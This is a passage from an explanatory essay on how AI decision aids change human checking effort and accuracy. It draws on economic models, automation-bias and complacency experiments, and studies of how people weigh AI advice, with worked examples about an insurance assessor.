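| 1.2 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.300 |

The loss is largest, about 23%, when λ is near 0.93 and the doctor has just stopped testing the remaining patients. When λ is above about 1.18, the AI improves quality, because a doctor under that much pressure finds few patients by herself. At λ = 0.5, she still tests after the AI's report, but less thoroughly, and treats 69% of the low-risk patients instead of 79%.

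Under entropy costs, the AI's report can never lower the doctor's own net value. Chen and colleagues show that it can when uncertainty is instead measured as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With the same treatment payoffs but a different prior and a different AI, quality falls by 22.5% and net value by 21.1%. Net value can fall only if the same test takes more effort on average after the AI's report than before it, which entropy costs rule out. Dean and Neligh's participants did not behave as entropy costs would imply, so a free report may not always benefit the person who receives it.

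### Attention that moves to routine cases

The doctor in that example stops looking, but in another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a nurse keeps looking and attends to different things. The nurse sorts patients into three serious categories and one routine one. A correct label is worth 30 for a serious patient and 5 for a routine one. Of 1,000 patients, 620 are routine and about 127 belong in each serious category. Attention takes a great deal of effort, with λ at 100.

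Working alone, the nurse never uses the routine label, because even a blind guess at one serious category is worth more than that label (3.8 against 3.1). She uses her limited attention to tell the serious categories apart, and labels 40% of the serious patients correctly, compared with a third if she guessed.

The AI divides the patients into two groups. The larger group contains 80% of the patients and is 70% routine, while the smaller group is 30% routine. In the larger group, the routine label is now the better guess. The nurse gives it to 85% of the patients there and correctly labels only about 7% of the serious ones. In the smaller group, she labels patients as before.

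Overall quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567, or 0.6%, and net value rises from 4.192 to 4.349. Such a small loss in quality could easily go unnoticed, even though the benefits shift substantially from serious patients to routine ones. The nurse now correctly labels 72 serious patients, down from 153, and 480 routine patients, up from none. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone auditing such a system measure accuracy separately for each category.

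Chen and colleagues prove that, under entropy costs, quality cannot fall when the task is to choose the correct label and either all labels have equal stakes or there are three or fewer labels. This covers an assessor who can pay, refuse or refer a claim, as long as each kind of claim has its own correct decision and only correct decisions earn anything extra. It doesn't cover the doctor, because she has two actions for three kinds of patient.

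### Better reports and clearer ones

If the AI lowers quality by revealing too little, making it more informative eventually fixes the problem. A perfect AI would tell the doctor exactly whom to treat, and quality would reach 0.6. But an AI that falls short of perfect can lead to worse decisions than no AI at all.

An AI could make the severity report for only some patients, chosen at random, and report nothing about the rest. As that share rises from zero to one, the AI becomes more informative, but quality falls in a straight line from 0.364 to 0.300. If the AI then also gives the complete answer for a growing share of patients, quality rises from 0.300 towards 0.6, but it doesn't get back to 0.364 until that share reaches 21%. Chen and colleagues prove that a path of this kind exists whenever some AI report lowers quality.

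Another example includes a safe option that is always worth 3 and two riskier actions, each worth 6 in the right circumstances and −12 in the wrong ones. Without the AI, the person learns enough to choose between the risky actions. A rough report from the AI makes her less sure half the time, and then she usually takes the safe option rather than investigate. With the report, the quality of her decisions falls from 5.36 to 4.42. An assessor who refers every doubtful claim to a colleague would be doing something similar.

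Making the AI's report easier to understand can also lower the quality of decisions. In an extension of the model, reading the report takes effort, and the person decides how carefully to read it. If reading takes enough effort, she ignores the report and investigates for herself, just as she would without the AI. If reading takes no effort, she takes in the whole report, which can lead her to stop investigating. In one numerical example, quality is 3.71 when she ignores the report and 3.47 when reading it takes no effort. Quality is slightly lower, at 3.45, when the report is moderately difficult, because she reads it less carefully and still does little investigating of her own. Even when an easier report lowers quality, it never lowers her net value in the model.

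### When looking is all or nothing

With two states, quality can fall only if some other assumption fails, such as the assumption that people can gather any amount of information. The fixed test described earlier rules that out. The test comes from the classical theory of sequential testing, in which a person may repeat it as often as she likes and stops when another one isn't worth it. Boyacı and colleagues calculate that she takes one test if her belief is between 0.4 and 0.6, and none otherwise, so her accuracy drops suddenly just above 0.6. This drop makes the accuracy curve non-convex, which is why the AI could make her less accurate.

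If she starts out 50% sure, the AI makes her less accurate only when a pass leaves her between 60% and 62.5% sure. Above that range, the AI rules out enough bad claims to make up for the test she skips. Her accuracy falls most, by almost 10 percentage points, when she starts just below 60% sure and the AI passes nearly every claim, because a pass then gives her little information but still leads her to skip the test.

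People also face an all-or-nothing choice when they can hand over a whole task. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. With the paper's default figures, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to her and 26 more to her institution. Suppose the task takes 2 units of her effort and she can't spot the AI's mistakes. Handing it over lowers her expected benefit by 1.4 but saves her 2, so she hands it over. The institution loses 2.6 in expected benefit. It gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does, so it values the saving at 0.6 and loses 2.0 overall.

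A better AI can make this worse. If the task takes her only 1 unit of effort, she does it herself when the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and her success rate is 75%. When the AI's success rate reaches 70%, she hands the task over, and the success rate falls to 70%. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model, in which a rational person accepts the AI's answer even when her own would be more accurate, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

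Workers who are good at spotting the AI's errors do better. They hand over the task and check the AI's work, and above a certain level of skill the institution gains too. But Huang and colleagues find that a small improvement in checking skill can backfire, because it may lead someone who used to do the task herself to hand it over before she can check it well enough.

### Weakening the AI to keep people working

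An employer who expects people to respond this way might prefer a worse AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) analyse that choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an AI and an employee both try to find out which project is best. The AI succeeds with probability E at no extra cost, and the employee succeeds with a probability that depends on her effort. When the AI makes the final decision, her effort matters only if the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives her less reason to try. Athey, Bryan and Gans describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

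Suppose that the employee and the company want the same project, and that the cost of her effort rises with the square of her chance of success. If she would succeed with probability b without the AI, she succeeds with probability b(1 − E) alongside it. The chance that at least one of them finds the answer is then

E + b(1 − E)²

For an employee who would succeed 80% of the time alone, the combined success rate falls at first as the AI improves. With an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time, her own success rate drops to 50% and the combined rate to 69%. The combined rate doesn't return to 80% until the AI succeeds 75% of the time. A company that could only get an AI with a 60% success rate would do better without it.

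The result depends on how good the employee was to begin with. If b is one half or less, every improvement in the AI raises the combined rate, because there was less human effort to lose. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that the company always prefers a better AI if the employee's effort responds weakly enough to it, or if her goals differ enough from the company's.

Instead of weakening the AI, the company can give the employee the final say. She then works harder when she and the company prefer different projects, because finding the answer herself lets her choose the one she likes. The company may even gain from what Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic" AI, which sometimes recommends projects she particularly dislikes, so that she works to avoid relying on it.

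Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later tested the prediction about effort on recruiters. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But the theory describes a second opinion, in which either the person or the AI can find the whole answer. The assessor's AI can't determine whether the claimant's account is true, and in case A, under time pressure, it gives her a reason to work harder. An insurer that weakened its document check to keep her alert could get both worse document checks and less effort from her.

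An employer also cannot easily close the gap by paying for accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people working grows without limit as the AI improves. If the AI is already right 99% of the time, even perfect human work raises accuracy by only one percentage point, so the bonus for each correct answer must be about a hundred times the value of the effort it rewards.

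### Consequences beyond the case at hand

The people who lose from saved effort may have no connection with the case. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that when people work to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to what everyone knows. For example, an assessor who phones claimants may discover a new kind of fraud and warn her colleagues. She gets little of that benefit herself, so she does not consider it when an AI gives her a reason to stop phoning.

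In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. As the AI's personal advice becomes more accurate, people learn less for themselves, and past a certain accuracy general knowledge can eventually disappear. Welfare is therefore highest at some intermediate level of accuracy. Chen and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion, that a perfect AI is always best, because they judge each decision separately and Acemoglu and colleagues also count how today's effort improves later decisions. How much this matters depends on how much people learn from one another's cases and whether they have other ways to share what they know. Such sharing always raises welfare in the model.

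### What has to hold for harm

A defender of the AI can reply that these results show that harm is possible, not that it is common. Chen and colleagues prove that a harmful report exists whenever G is not convex, but they do not estimate how often real tasks have that property or how often real AIs produce such reports. When people can acquire any amount of information, harm by their own standard requires at least three kinds of case. The AI must also weaken the person's reason to seek information that would still have improved her decisions, without contributing enough to make up for it. In the doctor's case, whether this happens depends on λ. Chen and colleagues chose their examples to show that harm can occur, and the losses in them range from 0.6% to 22.5%.

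The comparison also leaves out the value of the effort that people save. In the treatment example, the doctor saves 0.244 units of effort for a loss of 0.064 in quality. If everyone else gave her effort even 27% of the weight she gives it, the AI would be worth having. The figure is about 15% for the nurse and about 62% for the person with the safe option. These weights are not unreasonable when the saved time goes to other patients or claims. The example with the different measure of uncertainty is the only one where the AI does more harm than good even when saved effort gets full weight.

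So whether others are worse off depends partly on what people do with the time they save, which a measure of decision quality doesn't capture. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with records from one clinician who read the same 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases without AI and in 15 with it, and took about a third less time per case on average when using AI. The two-case difference could easily be chance. If it were real, a hospital would need to know whether the clinician used the saved time to read more X-rays to judge whether its patients were worse off overall.

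## The view that reliance is a lapse of monitoring

In the economic models, the assessor decides how much to check. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long argued that people often stop attending to a reliable machine without deciding to. Their attention drifts from a task that seems under control, perhaps without their realizing it. If these researchers are right, an assessor could phone every claimant whose documents pass, ask all the usual questions and still fail to notice that the story has changed since last week.

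### Complacency and automation bias

The idea comes from aviation, where people called crews complacent if they hurried through checklists or stopped watching their instruments closely. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 1981 paper in which E. L. Wiener blamed complacency on "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience and training.

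Complacency and automation bias overlap but differ. A complacent person fails to watch a machine that is doing a job by itself, as when a pilot doesn't check the altitude for ten minutes because the autopilot has always held it steady. Automation bias affects decisions, as when a warning light comes on and a pilot shuts down the engine without reading its gauges. Either can cause an omission error, but a commission error means following a wrong output, so it is a sign of automation bias.

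Researchers usually treated complacency and bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The economic model also predicts that people will look less when they are busy, because multitasking raises λ. A busy person who misses something therefore fits both explanations.

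### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the markers and gauges and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

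Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, and on average they followed 3.92 of the six, or 65%, even though the gauges or map in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong.

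The aid still improved their scores overall, as Skitka's averages show:

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it where it worked and about six fewer where it failed, partly because students without it had no wrong instructions to follow. So a student who wanted a high score was right to use it. She would have scored higher if she had also checked the gauges, and it isn't clear what she gained by not doing so. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than the others, though one would expect better tracking if they had been saving attention for something more useful. They also reported trying just as hard.

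Skitka also reports an experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, in which learning about omission and commission errors beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Students who had this training averaged 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. Neither adding a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction affected either kind of error. The training may have reduced only commission errors because a wary person can question an instruction she is given but has nothing to react to when an announcement is missing.

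### Professionals and current AI systems

Two studies published in 2026 measured commission errors among professionals and trainees. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. The experts generally did better with the AI, but they also abandoned correct estimates for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of the reversals in this study might have happened anyway, because experts who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer, and nobody did the task twice without the AI.

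The experts judged half of the images under a time limit, and they relied on the AI more when time was short. They didn't abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Either a lapse or a sensible response to pressure could again explain this. Experience reduced the experts' reliance on the AI but didn't remove it, which is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts are susceptible too.

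Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied 236 cadets at West Point. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The public answered an earlier survey, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, so the groups may differ in other ways.

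In the West Point study, people examined the evidence and answered before they received any advice. This is a good way to detect when someone abandons a correct judgement, but it can't show whether they would have looked less carefully if the algorithm's advice had come first, as it does for the assessor.

### Looking without noticing

Testing whether people who miss things have stopped looking requires measuring looking and noticing separately. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) did this with a simulated factory inspection, in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long it took.

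One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and put red marks around the defects, but the robot only simulated the inspection. Each of four blocks of 80 images contained 24 defects. In the first three blocks every defect had a mark, and in the fourth, five defects had none. People working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, compared with 3.30 for people working after the robot.

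Yet both groups seemed to inspect the boards equally carefully. Both groups got faster with practice, from about 19 seconds per board in the first block to 11 in the last two, but the people working with the robot were no faster than the others. The average area uncovered stayed between 87.5% and 92%. Both groups also said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task.

Cymek and colleagues think that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They point to an earlier experiment in which people called up the information they needed to detect an error, missed the error, and could not say afterwards what the information was. In another study, most pilots looked at the display showing their aircraft's flight mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

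The circuit-board result is fragile. The groups differed by less than one defect, and the difference is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-tailed test in the direction the researchers predicted. The researchers also left the fourth block, where the misses happened, out of their statistical comparison of area and time, although they describe search times as level throughout.

If the result holds up, it challenges the view that people ration attention sensibly. Someone who trusts the robot and wants to save effort should finish sooner, but these people spent just as long and found less. One could reply that students in a laboratory suspect they are being watched, so they reduced only the effort that nobody could see. If assessors did the same on the phone, an insurer could count calls and minutes and wrongly conclude that they were still checking properly. But the students were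 looking for the same defects as the robot, so they were giving a second opinion rather than doing one part of a divided task, as the assessor does.

### How often to check a reliable machine

A missed failure does not prove that anyone's attention lapsed. Neville Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and others have argued that someone with several things to watch should look only rarely at one that rarely fails, and so will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacent", writing in 2000 that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" (quoted by Aerossurance), when the fault may lie in the design of the system. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied a computer aid in health care, object similarly to "over-reliance". They think the term misrepresents why people miss things and so encourages remedies, such as training, that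 don't address all the causes.

A simple calculation shows how good monitoring can miss failures. Suppose that each look at the machine costs c, failures occur at a rate of r per second, and a failure costs w for every second until someone notices it. If a person looks every T seconds, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average. The total cost per second is then

c/T + rwT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(rw)).

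With c = 0.4, w = 1 and one failure every 500 seconds, the best interval between checks is 20 seconds. If an experimenter counted a failure as missed after ten seconds, even a person who monitored optimally would have a miss rate of 50%. If failures were a quarter as frequent, the best interval would double to 40 seconds and the miss rate would rise to 75%. The person would still miss fewer failures per hour (1.35 instead of 3.6), and their total cost would halve.

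The gauges in Skitka's experiment stayed in the red for ten seconds at a time. Someone who glanced at them every 17 seconds would catch 59% of the warnings, the same share of unannounced events that students with the aid caught. Whether 17 seconds is too long depends on how much a missed gauge matters compared with a slip in tracking, which the error counts alone don't show.

The students checking the circuit boards also had good reason to expect few misses from the robot. By the fourth block, it had marked 72 defects in a row without a miss. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a risk from an unbroken run of successes, puts the chance that it would miss the next one at 1 in 74. The robot then missed five out of 24. It remains hard to explain why the students kept spending so much time on a search that had become less effective.

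People also seem to make more errors with more reliable machines. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. They call this paradoxical, but the calculation above predicts a similar result, because a sensible person will miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer.

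Showing that people monitor badly requires comparing what they do with the best they could have done. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes that comparison for a flight simulation in which a machine handled one of several tasks. Unlike in the simpler model above, the best pattern of looking in this model is the same however reliable the machine is. People whose machine was constantly and highly reliable looked less efficiently, which suggests that they were not monitoring as well as they could. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as they got used to the machine.

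### Stakes, accountability and known errors

If people are saving effort sensibly, they should check more when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, when checking is easier or when they know the machine errs more often. These factors should matter little if their attention is lapsing, although a person with a lot at stake may also find it easier to stay alert. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias do appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

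Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied both the stakes and the effort of checking. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In the experiment on stakes (114 participants), people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. They also accepted fewer when the AI's explanation was easier to check. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, but on harder ones people accepted fewer wrong answers when given an explanation, because checking it took much less effort than solving the maze.

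Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable feature of how people think. Their results are good evidence that choice plays a part. But Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when other tasks competed for people's attention, and the people solving the mazes had no other task.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Similarly, the students in Skitka's experiment who most felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. These are correlations, and careful people may be more inclined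 to feel responsible.

The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is difficult to explain as a sensible saving of effort, because a pilot who wrongly believes she has seen the evidence can't be deciding whether it is worth checking.

Knowing about the machine's errors didn't protect people very well either. Skitka's students thought that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who gave higher estimates of its wrong instructions made fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44, although Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship. Even if the correlation is right, it might not mean that distrust led students to check, because those who checked more would also have caught more of the aid's mistakes.

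Comparing studies also suggests that stakes matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Of the studies that found bias, five recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their normal work. Three tested experts on realistic versions of their own tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (This breakdown adds up to ten studies, not nine.) All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on tasks from their own work.

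Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in earlier studies could come from people who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But the experts also knew more about the subject, and most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict outcomes, which is harder than judging present facts. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of stakes from those of knowledge and difficulty. The assessor is an expert doing her own job, but other people bear most of the consequences of her mistakes, so in that respect she is more like the crowd workers than the experts.

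## The view that people misweigh the machine's answer

An assessor can give a claim her full attention and still go wrong by giving the AI's report too much or too little weight. This mistake also affects her effort, because how sure she is after the report determines whether another phone call seems worth making. If the report changes her belief too much or too little, she will do the wrong amount of checking, even if she rations her attention perfectly from then on.

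In case A with an information cost of 1, a pass should leave her 50% sure that the claim is good. If she trusts the pass too much and becomes 75% sure, she is above the upper threshold of 73.1%, so she pays every passed claim without a call, even though half of them are bad. Her accuracy over all claims is then 75%, compared with 86.6% if she had interpreted the pass correctly. Her manager might blame inattention, but her only mistake was overestimating how likely a passed claim is to be good.

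### What distrust does to effort and errors

Boyacı and colleagues model the opposite mistake with a trust parameter, γ, which runs from 0 (she ignores the AI) to 1 (she believes it completely). Her belief after the report is a mixture of what she thought before and what she would think if she trusted the AI:

after a pass: µ+γ = (1 − γ)µ + γµ+

after a fail: µ−γ = (1 − γ)µ

The second formula has only one term because a fail that she fully believed would take her to zero.

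At γ = 0.5, a pass in case B raises her belief from 0.4 to only 0.6 instead of 0.8, and a fail lowers it to 0.2 instead of zero. If the information cost is still 1, a belief of 0.6 is back in the range where looking is worthwhile. So she phones claimants instead of paying every passed claim unread, and some calls lead her to refuse honest claims.

The table below compares full trust with half trust when the AI in fact makes no mistakes. Effort is how much work she expects her enquiries to take, averaged over all claims.

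| | Case A, γ = 1 | Case A, γ = 0.5 | Case B, γ = 1 | Case B, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after a pass | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Effort cost | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.045 |
| False positives | 6.7% | 2.5% | 10% | 4.8% |
| False negatives | 6.7% | 13.8% | 0 | 5.1% |
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 83.7% | 90% | 90.1% |

Distrust adds effort in case B but reduces it in case A, where it leaves her fairly confident that the claim is bad. The extra effort in case B achieves almost nothing overall, since it mostly exchanges false positives for false negatives. Mild distrust is enough to cause this, because she starts phoning in case B at any γ below 0.83. Below 0.33, she would also investigate claims that failed the AI's check, all of which are bad.

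Distrust can also make her work harder than she would without the AI. Suppose that 80% of claims are good and a pass should raise her belief that a claim is good to 0.9. Without the AI, she would pay every claim without reading it. At γ = 0.5, a fail lowers her belief only to 0.4, even though the claim is certainly bad. She therefore investigates these claims and ends up paying about one in eight of them.

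Boyacı and colleagues calculate errors from the assessor's own beliefs, so they get a different rate of false negatives. For case B at γ = 0.5, their formulas give false negatives as 13.8% of claims, because she believes that a fifth of the failed claims she refuses are good. If the AI is never wrong, none of those claims are good. The 13.8% would be correct if the AI wrongly failed a quarter of all good claims, as her doubts imply. Their result that distrust can raise false negatives above the level she would reach alone also holds only if the AI actually makes such mistakes.

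### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The trust parameter is an assumption, but researchers can measure how far an AI's answer actually moves people's estimates. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from past patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged each estimate against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

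The AI came closer to the specialists' verdict than 78% of the radiologists did. The radiologists moved towards its predictions, closing about 18% of the average gap, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI had never seen, reduced the radiologists' average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

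To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without the AI. They fitted a rule for how the AI's evidence changed each radiologist's odds that a condition was present:

log odds with the AI = b × log strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds without the AI

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the AI's prediction if the condition is present, divided by its probability if the condition is absent. Someone who measured that strength correctly and followed Bayes' rule would have b = d = 1. The best-fitting values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI less than a third of the weight they gave themselves, perhaps because people tend to overrate their own evidence. With b at 0.26, a radiologist who was 50% sure and received AI evidence with a strength of 4 would become 59% sure, when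 she should become 80% sure.

If the assessor in case B gave a pass that much weight, her belief would rise from 0.4 to a little over 0.5. She would then phone about nearly every claim the AI passed, instead of none.

Under-response alone cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse. A person who adjusts her opinion in the right direction, but not far enough, will sometimes keep a wrong opinion. But whenever the AI changes her decision, she makes the one a perfect reasoner would have made.

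### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists also seem to have treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just examined. Suppose a radiologist sees a clear sign of a rare condition, but the AI puts the probability at only 30%. She should become less sure, because the AI read the same image and should have found the sign too. But 30% is far above the usual rate for a rare condition, so on its own it looks like evidence for the condition. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them. A model in which they ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own also fitted their behaviour much better than either of two models in which they allowed for it.

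Economists call this correlation neglect, and it can cause large errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that a patient is ill is 6.5%. After two flags based on independent evidence, it is 83.1%. But if the doctor and the AI have read the same scan and always flag the same people, the chance after two flags is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated the flags as independent would wrongly put it at 83.1%.

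Real cases usually fall between these extremes. The framework measures where they fall by the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, which can be written ρ. In its main model, a person estimates a number and the loss is the average squared error. The model describes what she knew beforehand, her own evidence and the AI's evidence by their precisions, τ0, τH and τA, where a higher precision means less error. If she adds the three together as though they were independent, her average loss is

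1/T + 2ρτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

With τ0 and τH both equal to 1, her loss without the AI is 0.5. Adding an AI that is half as precise as she is (τA = 0.5) gives:

| Share of the AI's evidence she already has (ρ) | Loss if she allows for the overlap | Loss if she ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.480 |
| 0.8 | 0.493 | 0.528 |

At an overlap of 80%, she does worse with the AI than alone, even though a person who used it properly would still benefit. When the overlap is below 50%, the AI always helps, however imprecise it is, but above 50% it helps only if it is precise enough. At 80%, its precision would have to exceed 1.2, which is higher than her own, and at that level the AI alone would do better than the two together.

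Dividing the task should protect the assessor from this error. If the AI reads only the documents and she investigates only the account, they share no evidence, so she can't count any of it twice. The protection is weaker when the two inputs are related, because evidence about one is often evidence about the other.

For example, suppose a pass in case A leaves her 50% sure of the account. She phones the claimant, who gives dates that match the invoice. If matching dates are three times as common in true accounts as in false ones across all claims, evidence of that strength would make her 75% sure, enough to stop and pay. But if the AI passes only claims whose dates match, the false claims it passes have matching dates too, so the call gives her no new information and she should still be 50% sure.

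### When the weight should change from case to case

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found that people's treatment of an AI's advice follows a more complicated pattern than the constant discount implied by a single number such as 0.26. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) They asked 377 people to judge whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and then gave a second probability. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, but always following the AI would have made them right 76.3% of the time.

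Participants responded too little to the AI when they were unsure and too much when it contradicted a firm opinion. The AI said "Over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who weren't, so this answer should have multiplied the odds that someone was over 21 by about 2.8. Participants who had put the chance between 40% and 50% raised their estimates by about 8 percentage points after hearing it, compared with about 24 under Bayes' rule. But those who had put the chance at 10% or less, and at 2.5% on average, raised their estimates to 31.8%, compared with 6.6% under Bayes' rule.

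The comparison assumes that the participants' first estimates were well calibrated, and they may not have been. Someone who says 2.5% in a task where people are wrong almost four times in ten is probably too sure, and a large revision may correct some of that overconfidence. The small revisions by people whose first estimates were near the middle of the scale are harder to justify.

When the AI agreed with them, people who were already more than about 62% sure that someone was over 21 hardly changed their estimate on average. This could waste effort. An assessor who is 65% sure and gets agreement of the same strength from the AI should become 84% sure and stop looking. If she stays at 65% and the information cost is 1, she will keep investigating.

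Kovach and colleagues also told half of the participants how accurate the AI was overall and how often it was right about each age group. After the experiment, these participants estimated its accuracy somewhat better, but they had revised their beliefs in much the same way as the other half. Ignorance of the AI's error rate was therefore not the main reason participants misused its advice.

The right weight also depends on what information the person has that the AI lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) tested whether people take this into account. Participants could see an algorithm's predictions as they predicted demand for 20 products, and they sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Many seemed to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights each time. They stayed too close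 to the algorithm's prediction when their information was valuable and strayed too far from it when it wasn't. This habit, which the researchers call naive advice weighting, increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, participants were better at judging when to depart from the algorithm if they knew which features it used, and their prediction error was 25% lower. So part of the difficulty may be that people don't know which information the algorithm has already used.

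Averaging has a further problem in the two-input decision. Suppose the AI fails the documents, which puts the chance of a good claim at zero, but the assessor finds the account 90% convincing. An equal average is 45%, so she would keep investigating a claim that is certainly bad. If the documents pass in case B but she finds that the account is false, the average of 80% and zero is 40%, so she would still be in doubt about a claim she should refuse. No constant weight can fix this, because only the AI's answer matters after a fail and only the account matters after a pass.

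These studies describe two problems. Some people follow a machine too much or too little overall, and others follow it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure each problem when the AI gives a second opinion. The reliance level is how often the person goes with the AI when the two disagree.

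Suppose an assessor and an AI both judge whole claims and disagree on 100 of them. Fifty of these claims have clear scans, and the AI is right on 45 of them. The other 50 have blurred scans, and the AI is right on only 15.

| How she decides | Claims she gets right |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 60 |
| Follows it on clear scans only (reliance level 50%) | 80 |
| Follows it on 40 clear and 30 blurred scans (reliance level 70%) | 60 |
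| Follows it on 50 clear and 20 blurred scans (reliance level 70%) | 72 |

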